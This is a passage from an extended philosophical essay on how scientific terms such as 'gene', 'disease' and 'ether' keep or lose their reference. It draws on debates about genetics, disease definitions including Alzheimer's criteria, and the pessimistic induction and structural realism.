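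Waters also objects to Kitcher's third point. Chromosomes pair and separate by much the same molecular mechanism in yeast and in people, and gravity plays no part. Dominance would have been a better example, because it has several mechanisms. The allele for round peas is dominant because half the usual amount of enzyme is enough, whereas the allele for Huntington's disease is dominant because its protein is toxic. Even so, Waters thinks an account of each mechanism explains more than the word "dominant" does.

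Waters seems right about explanation, but his reply does not answer Kitcher's second point, which matters most for reference. Biologists can say what individual genes are, such as r and the white-eye allele, but they still have no formula for what all genes are.

### How the word carried on

Kitcher's account of "gene" uses his notion of reference potential, the set of events and descriptions through which speakers fix a term's reference. In his example, Sturtevant concluded in 1913 that two eye-colour mutations in flies, white and eosin, never separated and so were alleles of one gene. With more flies he would probably have seen them separate. Kitcher says that Sturtevant was using "gene" for a stretch of chromosome that is never broken by exchange, and that what he said was false. Later geneticists cited white and eosin as a standard case of two variants of one gene. What they said was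 true, because they were using the word for the stretch that covers both, a way of referring that Sturtevant's mistake had added to the term's reference potential.

Scientists who discover that a word refers to different things on different occasions can remove the ambiguity, as Benzer tried to do with "gene", or live with it, as geneticists ended up doing. Kitcher thinks this was reasonable, because geneticists can describe the DNA instead whenever the ambiguity causes trouble, and he is happy to have "genes to suit all comers".

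Brigandt objects that Kitcher mentions only three ways of fixing the reference of "gene", which pick out different things, and doesn't show that they fixed its reference and weren't just false beliefs about genes. He adds that a single reference potential cannot distinguish one varied concept from two concepts that share a word. Brigandt prefers to ask what inferences and explanations a concept supports. The classical concept lets people predict how traits will be distributed among offspring, and explain a difference between two individuals by a difference in their genes. The molecular concept lets them explain how a cell makes a particular RNA or protein. On this account there are two concepts, and some biologists still use the older one, for example to study how natural selection changes populations.

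Marcel Weber argued in 2005 that the reference of "gene" has drifted. Geneticists used whatever methods they had to decide what counted as a gene, and each new method picked out slightly different stretches of DNA, although no single shift was large enough to look like a change of subject. He does not think this counts against the reality of classical genes, since the word always referred to something real.

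Another reason the word lasted resembles Chang's explanation for "temperature". Breeding experiments place mutations along a chromosome in the same order as they occur along the DNA molecule. In 1964, Charles Yanofsky and his colleagues showed that this order also matches the order of the altered amino acids in the protein. So geneticists could keep using their old methods to study molecules, and never reached a point where they needed a new word.

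Biologists still differ over the word. For *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes* (2004), Stotz, Griffiths and Knight surveyed biologists at the University of Sydney to test whether people in different fields think of genes differently, and found tentative support for some of the differences that philosophers had proposed. In *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, Griffiths and Stotz later distinguished three concepts. Biologists use the instrumental gene to interpret breeding experiments. The nominal gene is a sequence named in a database, so that biologists can be sure they are discussing the same thing. The postgenomic gene is whatever collection of sequences the cell uses to make a given product, even if they are scattered or overlap with others.

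Official definitions haven't settled what counts as a gene. Orgogozo and colleagues (2016) recount that a group of specialists responsible for standardising descriptions of DNA argued for two days before agreeing on a definition of "gene". The body that names human genes defines one as a DNA segment that contributes to "phenotype/function". Taken literally, this includes the control sequence for thumbs. Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a gene is the set of sequences that encode a group of related products, which excludes that control sequence.

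### Removing the gene for a disease

Sickle cell disease is a simple case for someone whose goal is to remove the gene for a disease. Patients have inherited two copies of the gene for beta-globin, a part of haemoglobin, in which a single base is altered. In the classical sense, "the gene for sickle cell disease" refers to this altered version, so the goal has a single target. A doctor could achieve it by changing the base back.

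In the molecular sense, the gene is the whole beta-globin sequence, which healthy people have too. Removing it would leave the patient unable to make adult haemoglobin, and so replace sickle cell disease with a severe form of another inherited anaemia, beta thalassaemia. As with the wrinkled pea, the problem comes from a fault in a gene the organism needs.

Doctors can also treat the disease without changing the altered gene. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment in which technicians edit a patient's blood stem cells, cutting a control sequence in a gene on a different chromosome. That gene's product normally shuts down the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth, and after the edit the cells make that form again. In the trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. They still have the sickle alleles and can pass them on to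 their children, so the treatment serves the goal of making patients well but not the goal of eradicating the allele. Eradication would also have a drawback, because people with one sickle allele are much less likely to develop severe malaria.

Retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited loss of sight, is more like the two kinds of wrinkled pea. Mutations in any of more than 80 genes can cause it. In most families, "the gene for this disease" refers to a definite gene, but that gene differs between families, so two affected parents can have children who see normally. A hospital that wanted to remove *the* gene for retinitis pigmentosa would have to replace that goal with a long list of genes to remove.

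A list doesn't help much for type 2 diabetes. In a 2024 paper, Ken Suzuki and colleagues compared the DNA of about 2.5 million people, 428,000 of them with the disease, and found 1,289 separate signals of variants that affect the risk. The strongest common variant is in an intron of the gene *TCF7L2*, and each copy raises the odds of diabetes by about 40 per cent. Roughly half of people with European ancestry have at least one copy. Many of them never become diabetic, while many people without it do. Mice that lack the gene altogether die soon after birth.

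A gene for a disease was supposed to make the difference between having it and not having it. None of the 1,289 variants does that in general, so the original goal does not now have 1,289 objects. One of them might make the difference for someone who would otherwise fall just short of developing diabetes, though nobody could tell which. A few families have a rare form of diabetes caused by a fault in one gene, and for them "the gene for diabetes" refers to that gene. For everyone else, the phrase refers to nothing, even though every variant on the list is real and biologists know where each signal lies.

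## Health and disease: terms that also evaluate

Someone who wants to remove the gene for diabetes assumes that diabetes is a disease. Few people would dispute that, but people who accept the same biology disagree about whether infertility, the menopause and drug addiction are diseases. People who call a condition a disease are usually describing the body and also judging that the condition is bad for whoever has it and worth treating. "Water" and "gene" carry no such judgement. A bridge law for "disease" would also have to account for this judgement, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether biology can account for it.

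Naturalists think biological facts alone determine whether a condition is a disease. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* contrasts them with normativists, who think it depends on value judgements, and hybrid theorists, who think it depends on both.

### Boorse's statistical theory

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed the best-known naturalist theory, in which the function of an organ or process is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that lowers some function below the level typical of the person's reference class, "an age group of a sex of a species". A 40-year-old man therefore has a disease if something inside him makes his heart pump much less well than the hearts of most men of about his age.

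If Boorse is right, scientists can reduce "disease" to biology and statistics. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* quotes his view that recognising diseases is "a matter of natural science, not evaluative decision". He kept the evaluation for another word, "illness". *Does disease incite a stronger moral appeal than health?* explains that he used it for a disease that is undesirable and somewhat incapacitating. On his view, then, a person could have a disease that nobody has any reason to treat.

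Tooth decay is a common counterexample to Boorse's definition, because it is a disease even where most people have it. *The dental anomaly* reports that Boorse acknowledged the problem but thought there were too few such cases to justify splitting the definition. It also notes that just over a third of British adults now have obvious decay. If Britons were the reference class, the definition would count a rotten tooth as normal in the past but diseased now, because other people's teeth have improved.

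Critics also say, as *Mental Health Without Well-being* notes, that Boorse has no value-free way of choosing the reference class. Osteoporosis shows why this matters. Doctors diagnose it when a wo's bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for healthy *young* women. If densities follow a bell curve, about 0.6 per cent of young women fall below that line, but about a third of American women over 80 do. Boorse compares people with others of their own age, and by that standard most of that third have ordinary bones and no disease, though their hips break just as easily however they are classified. Doctors use young women as the standard because they want to prevent fractures. I think this is a more serious problem for Boorse's theory than tooth decay, since it affects every disease that becomes common with age.

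### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield proposed the leading hybrid theory in 1992, mainly for mental disorders. He defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, in which a mechanism in the body or mind fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Biologists can investigate the dysfunction, but whether it is harmful depends on values.

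Depression may be a counterexample. Some evolutionary psychologists have suggested that low mood evolved because it makes people give up hopeless efforts. If they are right, some severe depressions might involve no dysfunction, and Wakefield would have to say that these patients have no disorder, however much they suffer. He could reply that doctors also relieve the pain of childbirth without calling it a disorder. That is a fair reply about treatment, but on his account a health service whose goal was to treat every mental disorder would have to settle a question about human prehistory to know whom to treat.

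### The normativists

H. Tristram Engelhardt argued in 1974 that values shape what doctors count as disease, and his main example was masturbation. Many eighteenth- and nineteenth-century doctors considered it a serious disease, blamed it for insanity and blindness, and sometimes operated to stop it. A simple version of this view has a problem, because if a society's values are enough to make something a disease, the society can never be wrong about which things are diseases.

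Rachel Cooper's 2002 version is more careful. A condition is a disease if it is bad for the person who has it, the person is unlucky to have it, and doctors could in principle treat it. An unwanted pregnancy can meet all three criteria, but hardly anyone thinks it is a disease. Cooper could exclude it by requiring that something in the body has gone wrong, but that would make her account a hybrid theory.

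### Drapetomania

In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness. He called it drapetomania, from the Greek for a runaway slave and for madness. He assumed that slavery was good for enslaved people, so only a sick person would want to leave. He also proposed a disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, to explain why enslaved people seemed lazy.

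Boorse and Wakefield can both say that Cartwright was wrong to call drapetomania a disease, because nothing in a person who flees captivity is working badly. Cooper can say so too, because escape was not bad for those who escaped. Only the view that a society's prevailing values determine what counts as a disease implies that drapetomania was one in the slaveholding South, which is a strong reason to reject that view.

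Cartwright posited an illness, drapetomania, to explain why enslaved people ran away, much as Le Verrier posited the planet Vulcan to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The people did run away, but no illness made them do it. In this respect drapetomania differs from hysteria, whose patients did have seizures and paralyses.

### Homosexuality and the vote of 1973

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality in its diagnostic manual from the first edition in 1952. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in treatment. Experts who read the men's psychological tests did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. From 1970 gay activists disrupted the association's meetings and demanded a change. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the manual, then proposed that a mental disorder must regularly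 cause distress or be associated with a general impairment in social functioning, a criterion that many gay people did not meet.

The American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, who upheld the decision in 1974 by 5,854 votes to 3,810.

Critics mocked the idea of settling a scientific question by a vote, but Hooker's result was evidence against the common belief that gay men were bound to be badly adjusted. Still, Spitzer had no experiment showing that distress and social functioning were the right criteria. Boorse, whose theory counts contributions to reproduction, allowed that exclusive homosexuality might be a disease in his sense, though not an illness. One can therefore describe the decision as a discovery that homosexuality had never been a disorder, or as a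 change in the rule for what counts as one. If it was a discovery, a psychiatrist who wanted to cure his patients of homosexuality in 1960 was wrong to think it was a disorder.

### Tuberculosis

In 1882 the German physician Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Doctors had long known consumption of the lungs, but they disagreed about whether it was the same disease as scrofula, a swelling of the glands in the neck, or lupus vulgaris, which destroys the skin. Koch's bacterium caused all of them. "Tuberculosis" gained a firm biological definition and came to apply to more conditions, and nobody had to change their mind about whether any of these conditions was bad.

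Even so, having the bacterium is not the same as having the disease. The World Health Organization estimates that about a quarter of the world's people have caught it, and that only 5 to 10 per cent of them will fall ill. Doctors say the others have an infection but not tuberculosis. Although they know exactly which organism is responsible, they still consider what it does to the person when deciding whether to call the condition tuberculosis.

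### What Finns count as a disease

For *What is a disease?* (2012), Tikkinen, Leinonen and colleagues sent a questionnaire in Finland in 2010 to 3,000 randomly chosen laypeople, 1,500 doctors, 1,500 nurses and all 200 members of parliament. Of these, 3,280 people (53 per cent) replied. They rated on a five-point scale whether each of 60 conditions was a disease and whether the state should pay to treat it. The order of the questions varied.

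| Response in all four groups | Conditions |
|---|---|
| At least 80% said it was a disease | Breast, prostate and lung cancer, pneumonia, heart attack, both main types of diabetes, schizophrenia, HIV/AIDS, malaria, osteoporosis, autism |
| At least 80% said it was not | Wrinkles, grief, smoking, homosexuality, ageing |
| At least 20% said it was and at least 20% said it was not | Premenstrual syndrome, erectile dysfunction, infertility, menopause, gambling addiction, drug addiction, age-related muscle loss, malnutrition, lactose intolerance, needing glasses |

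The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because three of the twelve conditions in the first row were certain to appear there. The researchers excluded anyone who did not call breast cancer, pneumonia and heart attack diseases, reasoning that such people had probably misunderstood the questionnaire. Moynihan (2013), in *What is disease?*, adds that some respondents accepted "motivational deficiency disorder", a condition he had invented for an April Fool's article about extreme laziness.

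Doctors were the most willing to call a condition a disease, followed by nurses, members of parliament and laypeople, but people within each group disagreed too. In a later survey, Tikkinen, Rutanen and colleagues (2019) found that psychiatrists were even more willing to call mental conditions diseases.

Across the 60 conditions, people's judgement that something was a disease and their willingness to spend public money on it had a correlation of 0.96, as normativists would expect. But the two questions were next to each other on the form, which may have encouraged people to match their answers. A naturalist can also say that people first decide what is a disease and then want to pay for treating it. Lactose intolerance is harder for the naturalist to explain. Most adults in the world stop making the enzyme that digests milk sugar, as other mammals do after weaning, so Boorse and Wakefield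 would both have trouble calling it a disease. It is a nuisance mainly in countries like Finland, where people drink a lot of milk.

### Whether Alzheimer's disease needs symptoms

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described a patient who had become demented in her early fifties. After her death he had found plaques and tangles in her brain, which scientists now know consist of the proteins amyloid and tau. For a long time doctors could see these only at autopsy. Brain scans and tests of spinal fluid and blood can now detect them in living people. Such measurable signs of a biological process are called biomarkers.

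van der Molen, Boenink and colleagues (2025), in *Changing definitions of disease*, compared ten sets of diagnostic criteria published between 1984 and 2024. The first required dementia. The 2007 version required a memory impairment and an abnormal biomarker, and in 2018 a committee of American researchers dropped symptoms from the definition altogether. The number of requirements mostly fell over time, and van der Molen and colleagues complain that the committees seldom explained what problem each revision was meant to solve.

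A group convened by the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, confirmed the biological definition in 2024. Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* that one abnormal result on an approved test for amyloid or early changes in tau is enough for a diagnosis, even in someone with perfect memory. Symptoms determine only the clinical stage, from 1 (none) to 6 (severe dementia). They point out that in early trials of anti-amyloid drugs, which selected patients by their symptoms, 30 per cent had normal amyloid scans, so they were being treated for a disease they did not have.

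The International Working Group, a separate panel of specialists, agrees that symptoms alone are not enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, but holds that biomarkers alone are not enough either. *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) sets out its position that most people with abnormal biomarkers and normal cognition are only "at risk". The paper cites an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid in his brain has a 21.9 per cent chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk of a man without amyloid. In research cohorts, 17 per cent of people with amyloid alone developed mild impairment within six years. The group makes an exception for a few people who are almost certain to become ill, such as carriers of certain mutations, and classes them as having presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

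Jack and colleagues answer that many people with amyloid never develop symptoms because something else kills them first, which doesn't make the disease harmless. They compare it with cancer, which doctors diagnose before it causes symptoms. Dubois and colleagues reply that early cancers grow steadily towards symptoms over a fairly predictable time. This isn't true of all cancers, since many small prostate tumours never cause symptoms. But it doesn't follow that amyloid is a disease, because some doctors think those tumours should not be called cancer either.

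The number of people who have Alzheimer's disease depends heavily on how the disease is defined. In 2023 Anders Gustavsson and colleagues estimated that 32 million people worldwide had Alzheimer's dementia, 69 million had milder impairment with amyloid, and 315 million had amyloid but no impairment. All 416 million have the disease under the American criteria, but not many more than 101 million do under the International Working Group's.

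The two sides have not come closer since. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, restates the case for the biological definition, though she advises against testing people without symptoms outside research. *From clinical judgment to biology* finds the International Working Group's position more prudent for ordinary practice. Some doctors are not waiting for the two sides to agree, and *Real-world anti-amyloid therapy beyond traditional symptomatic populations* includes a patient with no cognitive impairment who received an anti-amyloid drug.

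### What "cure Alzheimer's" asks for

The drug donanemab removes amyloid. Eli Lilly's trial of it enrolled 1,736 people with mild impairment or mild dementia, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Eli Lilly announces positive top-line results from the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ2 trial of donanemab* (2023). Dementia Researcher reports that among participants with intermediate levels of tau, 34 per cent had cleared their amyloid after six months and 71 per cent after a year. Yet these patients continued to get worse. Over 76 weeks, those on the drug lost about 6 points on a 144-point scale of memory and everyday abilities, while those on placebo lost about 9, a 35 per cent slower decline with the drug.

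Someone who wanted to cure Alzheimer's disease, and meant by this clearing the amyloid that leads to the diagnosis, would count the trial as a success for most of these patients within a year. Someone who meant restoring patients' memory would say it cured nobody. A defender of the biological definition can reasonably reply that the disease is still there because tau tangles remain after the amyloid has gone. But even a drug that removed both proteins might not restore nerve cells that had already died.

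Dubois and colleagues note that a high dose of another drug, gantenerumab, cleared about as much amyloid as a drug that American regulators had approved, but did not help patients. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) describes interim results for diranersen, which targets tau. After 96 weeks, patients on the most effective dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. This implies that both groups got worse, the first by about 1.8 points and the second by about 2.9.

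Defining the disease by symptoms and biomarkers together does not establish what counts as a cure, either. A severely demented woman whose amyloid is gone no longer meets both conditions, but nobody would tell her family that she had been cured. People who want to cure a disease want more than for the patient to stop meeting its definition.

A healthy 65-year-old man with amyloid has a disease for doctors to cure under the American criteria, but a risk for them to lower under the International Working Group's. Dubois and colleagues add that under the biological definition, drug companies might test preventive drugs by their effect on biomarkers alone, without showing that anyone's memory benefits.

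### Whether new facts are enough

There is a good case that science can change which conditions count as diseases while everyone's values stay the same. Koch did this for scrofula. Doctors also stopped treating masturbation as a disease partly because they learned that it does not cause insanity, and a doctor who had worried only about insanity had no values to revise. Eli Lilly is now testing donanemab in about 3,000 people who have signs of Alzheimer's disease but no symptoms, with the main results due in late 2027. *Obstacles and solutions for implementing amyloid‐targeting treatments in Europe* argues that if such trials succeed, doctors will need the biological definition of the disease in ordinary practice too. If they do succeed, members of the International Working Group who object that the label does healthy people harm and no good could accept it without changing what they care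 about.

The case against expecting more evidence to settle who has Alzheimer's disease is that the two committees already agree on most of the facts and still classify some 300 million people differently. Neither a scan nor a successful trial can show how high a person's risk must be before it counts as a disease. In the earlier donanemab trial, about a quarter of the patients on the drug had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms, and three deaths were linked to the drug. People who knew exactly how long the drug delays dementia could still disagree about whether the delay was worth that risk to someone who feels well.

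These answers are compatible if we distinguish changing values from relying on them. New facts can show whether a condition meets a standard that people already hold, but they do not supply the standard. Boorse would say that his theory needs no such standard, but the choice of young women as the reference class for osteoporosis suggests that doctors need one.

Some philosophers would stop trying to define "disease". *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* lists Marc Ereshefsky among them. He proposes that doctors describe a person's physical state and say separately whether they value it or want to change it. This would be redescription, since the conditions are all real. The 65-year-old's doctor could tell him that he has amyloid in his brain, that his memory is normal and that his chance of Alzheimer's dementia is about 22 per cent. He would then know everything the two committees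 know about him, and could decide about the drug without finding out whether he is ill.

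## How often scientific terms survive: the pessimistic induction and structural realism

Philosophers write about phlogiston, temperature and the gene because their histories are instructive, so these examples are a poor guide to how often scientific terms lose their referents. Someone whose goal uses a current scientific term, such as clearing amyloid from a patient's brain, might want to know how likely that term is to turn out to refer to nothing. The closest thing to an estimate comes from a dispute about whether a theory's success is good evidence that the things it posits exist.

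### Laudan's list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the dispute to Paris in the 1890s, when writers such as Leo Tolstoy predicted that later generations would regard some of the science of the day as people then regarded medieval scholasticism. In 1978 Putnam restated the worry in terms of reference. If no term scientists used more than fifty years or so ago referred, then by induction no present term will turn out to refer either, except perhaps words for observable things. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the pessimistic induction. Putnam thought the conclusion disastrous and relied on the causal theory of reference to avoid it. On his charitable reading, "phlogiston" and "ether" did not refer, but Dalton's "atom" and Bohr's "electron" did, even though both men were wrong about a good deal.

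Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably close to the truth and that their central terms refer, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) replied with a list of twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, we now think, refer to nothing. The list includes phlogiston, caloric, vital force, the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours, two kinds of ether and spontaneous generation. Laudan added that for every highly successful theory whose terms we now think refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms we think do not.

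The optical ether is Laudan's strongest case. Physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a prize in Paris. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. James Clerk Maxwell later considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Laudan points out that atomic theories did badly over the same period. A scientist in the 1840s who judged by success would have thought "ether" more likely to refer than "atom".

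"Ether" may not belong on the list. Psillos thinks it referred to the electromagnetic field, and Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg had suggested in 1982 that it might refer. In *Realism Without the Real* (1984), Laudan objected that such a view lets a term's reference depend on what scientists wanted to explain, regardless of how they explained it. The objection seems fair, but it means that his six-to-one ratio depends on a theory of reference as well as on history. The ratio is also a guess, because Laudan did not count theories, and it is not obvious how to decide where one theory ends and the next begins.

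### False theories and empty terms

Some versions of the pessimistic induction are about theories, and others are about terms. In 1981 the philosopher William Newton-Smith considered the claim that scientists will find any theory to be false within about 200 years. Putnam's version was that the terms of old theories refer to nothing. A theory is false if its central terms refer to nothing, but it can also be false when all its terms refer. Laudan gives the example of geologists before the 1960s, who explained a great deal while believing that continents do not move sideways. That belief was false, but their word "continent" still referred to real things.

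Lavoisier's 1789 table of simple substances can be used for a small count of both kinds of failure. It has 33 entries, and Lavoisier took each to be a substance that chemists had not yet decomposed and could treat as an element.

| Entries | Number | Elements? | Does the word refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen, carbon, sulphur, phosphorus, the "boracic radical" (boron) and 17 metals | 24 | Yes | Yes |
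| Light, lime, magnesia, baryta, alumina, silica | 6 | No | Yes |
| The muriatic and fluoric radicals | 2 | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Caloric | 1 | No | No |

The two doubtful entries are the substances Lavoisier expected to remain when oxygen was removed from two acids. Neither acid contains oxygen, so nothing quite fits his description, though chlorine and fluorine come close. Lavoisier was wrong about the status of at least seven entries (21 per cent), but only one word (3 per cent) clearly refers to nothing. Including the two doubtful words raises that figure to 9 per cent.

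One table is weak evidence, and this one is biased towards terms that survived because most of its entries were substances chemists had samples of. A physicist's list from the same decade would have included caloric, the ether and one or two electrical fluids. But the table shows why the two rates need separate estimates. Someone who wants to remove lead from a pipe needs "lead" to refer, but it doesn't matter if chemists are wrong about lead in other ways.

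### The base-rate reply

Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that even if Laudan's ratio is right, success could still be a reliable sign of truth, because the ratio also depends on how many of the proposed theories were true. He wrote about true and false theories, but the same arithmetic applies to theories whose central terms refer and theories whose central terms don't. The numbers below are invented. In both periods, every theory whose central terms refer is successful, and so is one in twenty of the rest.

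| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Theories whose terms refer | 10 | 605 |
| Successful ones among them | 10 | 605 |
| Theories whose terms are empty | 1,200 | 605 |
| Successful ones among them | 60 | 30 |
| Share of successful theories whose terms are empty | 86% | 5% |

In the early period, successful theories whose terms refer to nothing outnumber successful theories whose terms refer by six to one, as Laudan said. Success is still good evidence that a theory's terms refer, since it raises the chance from less than 1 per cent to 14 per cent in the early period and from 50 to 95 per cent in the later one. Laudan's ratio might therefore show only that most early theories were bad guesses, and would not show that success is a bad test of whether terms refer.

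This is a good reply to Laudan, but it doesn't reassure anyone about a term in use today. Whether we are in something like the early or the later period depends on what proportion of today's theories have terms that refer, which is what the two sides disagree about. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that the problem affects realists just as much, because inferring truth from success also requires a base rate that nobody knows. They recommended arguing about particular theories and the evidence for them. For the patient with amyloid, this would mean looking at the brain scans and the chemistry rather than at past failures such as the crystal spheres.

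### Random samples

Moti Mizrahi objected that Laudan had chosen his examples to make a point, and took a random sample instead. In a 2013 paper he searched three scientific dictionaries and a historical companion to science for the word "theory", found 124 instances and picked 40 with a random number generator. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these theories and still disputed about 12 per cent, and they accepted the rest.

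In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi sampled posits, which is closer to counting terms. He searched three reference works, found 1,046 entries and again drew 40. He classified 32 as accepted, including the electron, the enzyme and the isotope. He classified five as debated, including superstrings and the multiverse, and three as abandoned, namely the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

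The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) describes the 2013 study as a welcome attempt to collect data but lists several problems with it. Most of the reference works describe present-day science, so they are likely to leave out theories that scientists have dropped. Recent theories have also had less time to run into contrary evidence. And if 15 or 27 per cent of theories fail, failure is too common to count as a miracle.

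The first problem seems the most serious, and it applies to the sample of posits too. Counting the abandoned terms in a modern dictionary of physics underestimates how many there have been, because the dictionary leaves out many that are now forgotten. Mizrahi replies that these dictionaries do have entries for phlogiston and caloric, but those are famous failures. He also searched recent journal articles for the word "posit" and found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics, against Laudan's twelve abandoned ones. This comparison shows very little, because Laudan was not trying to list every abandoned posit, and articles published since 1982 rarely propose things that scientists gave up long before.

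His classifications are also open to question. Embryologists broadly accept epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of being present in miniature from the start. He lists "jumping genes" as debated, but these are transposons, and few biologists doubt that they exist. Moving both to the accepted column leaves only two of the 40 posits abandoned. The sample is also small. With three failures out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 20 per cent.

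A better study would start from an old source, such as a textbook from 1850, and trace every theoretical term in it to the present, as the count from Lavoisier's table does on a tiny scale. Michael Devitt proposes a suitable measure, the ratio of posits that definitely exist to those that definitely do not or whose status is indeterminate. He thinks this ratio has risen over time, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

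### Recent science and Vickers's list

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach defends realism about well-supported current theories, such as the atomic theory of matter and the theory of evolution. His argument, which he developed in a 2011 article, starts from evidence that the number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. If the total doubles every 20 years, half of all scientific work is less than 20 years old, and only a thirty-second is more than a century old. Fahrbach says every theory on Laudan's list comes from the first 5 per cent of scientific work. He thinks an opponent would struggle to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted and then abandoned in the last 50 to 80 years.

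Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, regards this as a tacit claim that our own period is special. He had argued earlier that a scientist in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same about the theories of the previous sixty years, and would have been wrong. Florian Müller adds that the number of papers is a poor measure of progress, since basic results usually come more easily than advances in a mature field.

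Wray is right that people in 1950 could have been overconfident, as geologists who believed in fixed continents were. But the pattern he describes is less uniform than his argument requires, because the germ theory of disease, natural selection and the periodic table all date from before 1890 and are still accepted. The geologists also gave up a theory without giving up a term, so their mistake gives us more reason to doubt current theories than to doubt that current terms refer.

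In 2013 Peter Vickers compiled a list of twenty false theories that had produced impressive successes. They include theories of caloric, phlogiston and the ether, and William Rankine's theory that heat is the motion of tiny vortices, all of which posit something that doesn't exist. Several others are mistaken about things that do exist. Arnold Sommerfeld correctly calculated the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum in 1916 by assuming that electrons travel in elliptical orbits. Electrons exist but have no such orbits. Immanuel Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot from his false belief that Jupiter had recently ejected it as a comet. Like Laudan, Vickers chose his cases by hand, so neither list can show how often terms survive.

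Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction in 2006. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, so today's scientists are probably failing in the same way. One of his cases is Darwin's 1868 theory of heredity, in which every part of a parent's body gives off particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. It seems not to have occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument needs the pessimistic induction to support it, because an alternative nobody has yet thought of may keep most of what current theories posit. Many alternatives do, but biologists dropped gemmules altogether. Stanford's argument, like Laudan's, rests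 on a few detailed cases, and there is no way to count the theories nobody has thought of.

### What survived of the ether

Some realists concede that many old theories were false but argue that the parts responsible for their success survived. Kitcher and Psillos developed this reply in the 1990s. Kitcher distinguished the posits that a theory's explanations actually use from those that only seem to have to exist if the explanations are to hold, and he put the ether in the second group.

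Kyle Stanford objects that realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise that the two coincide. Psillos answers that one can often identify the source of a theory's success before anyone replaces the theory. Astronomers used Newton's law to show that the pull of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by 531 arcseconds per century, and Einstein accepted this explanation while looking for the cause of the remaining 43. The example is convincing, but the parts responsible for success are much easier to identify in Newton's theory of gravity than in theories of the ether.

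John Worrall suggested in 1989 that what lasts is mathematical structure, a view known as structural realism. He revived an argument that Henri Poincaré had made in 1900 about Fresnel's laws of reflection. Suppose that light strikes glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and bends to an angle r inside it. Ignoring signs, Fresnel found that the amplitude of the reflected wave, divided by that of the incoming wave, is

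sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

when the light vibrates parallel to the surface, and

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

when it vibrates in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays. For ordinary glass and an angle i of 60 degrees, r is about 35.3 degrees. The first ratio is then about 0.42 and the second about 0.04. The energy of a wave depends on the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects about 18 per cent of the light that vibrates parallel to its surface and 0.2 per cent of the rest. Polarising sunglasses cut the glare from a wet road because reflection from water is lopsided in the same way.

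Fresnel took the amplitude of a light wave to be how far the particles of the ether moved. Physicists now take it to be the strength of an electric field, but they use the same equations. Poincaré concluded that the equations express real relations between things whose nature we cannot know, and that it hardly matters whether we call one of those things motion or electric current.

Fresnel's laws are an unusually clean example of structure surviving a change of theory. Physicists more often keep old equations only as approximations, as they did with Newton's, and they drop others completely, so structure can disappear too. Laudan points out that claims about the ether's density and fine structure could not survive even as approximations, because modern physics contains nothing they could describe.

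Ladyman applies structural realism to the phlogiston theory, which had no equations to preserve. Chemists still class burning, rusting and breathing together and treat smelting as their reverse, and he thinks the theory got this pattern of relations right. His case widens the idea of structure considerably and makes it harder to say in advance what would count as losing structure. Sendall (2026), in *From Grounding to Stabilisation*, tries to supply a test that counts relations as real if they stay the same, within a stated tolerance, under a stated set of changes, but someone still has to choose the changes and the tolerance.

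If only structure survives when theories change, a goal survives to the extent that it was about structure. An optician in 1850 who wanted less glare from a lens had a goal that later physicists could take over unchanged. Michelson and Morley's goal of measuring how fast the Earth moves through the ether did not survive, because there turned out to be no ether, even though physicists kept the equations for light.

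### Newman's objection

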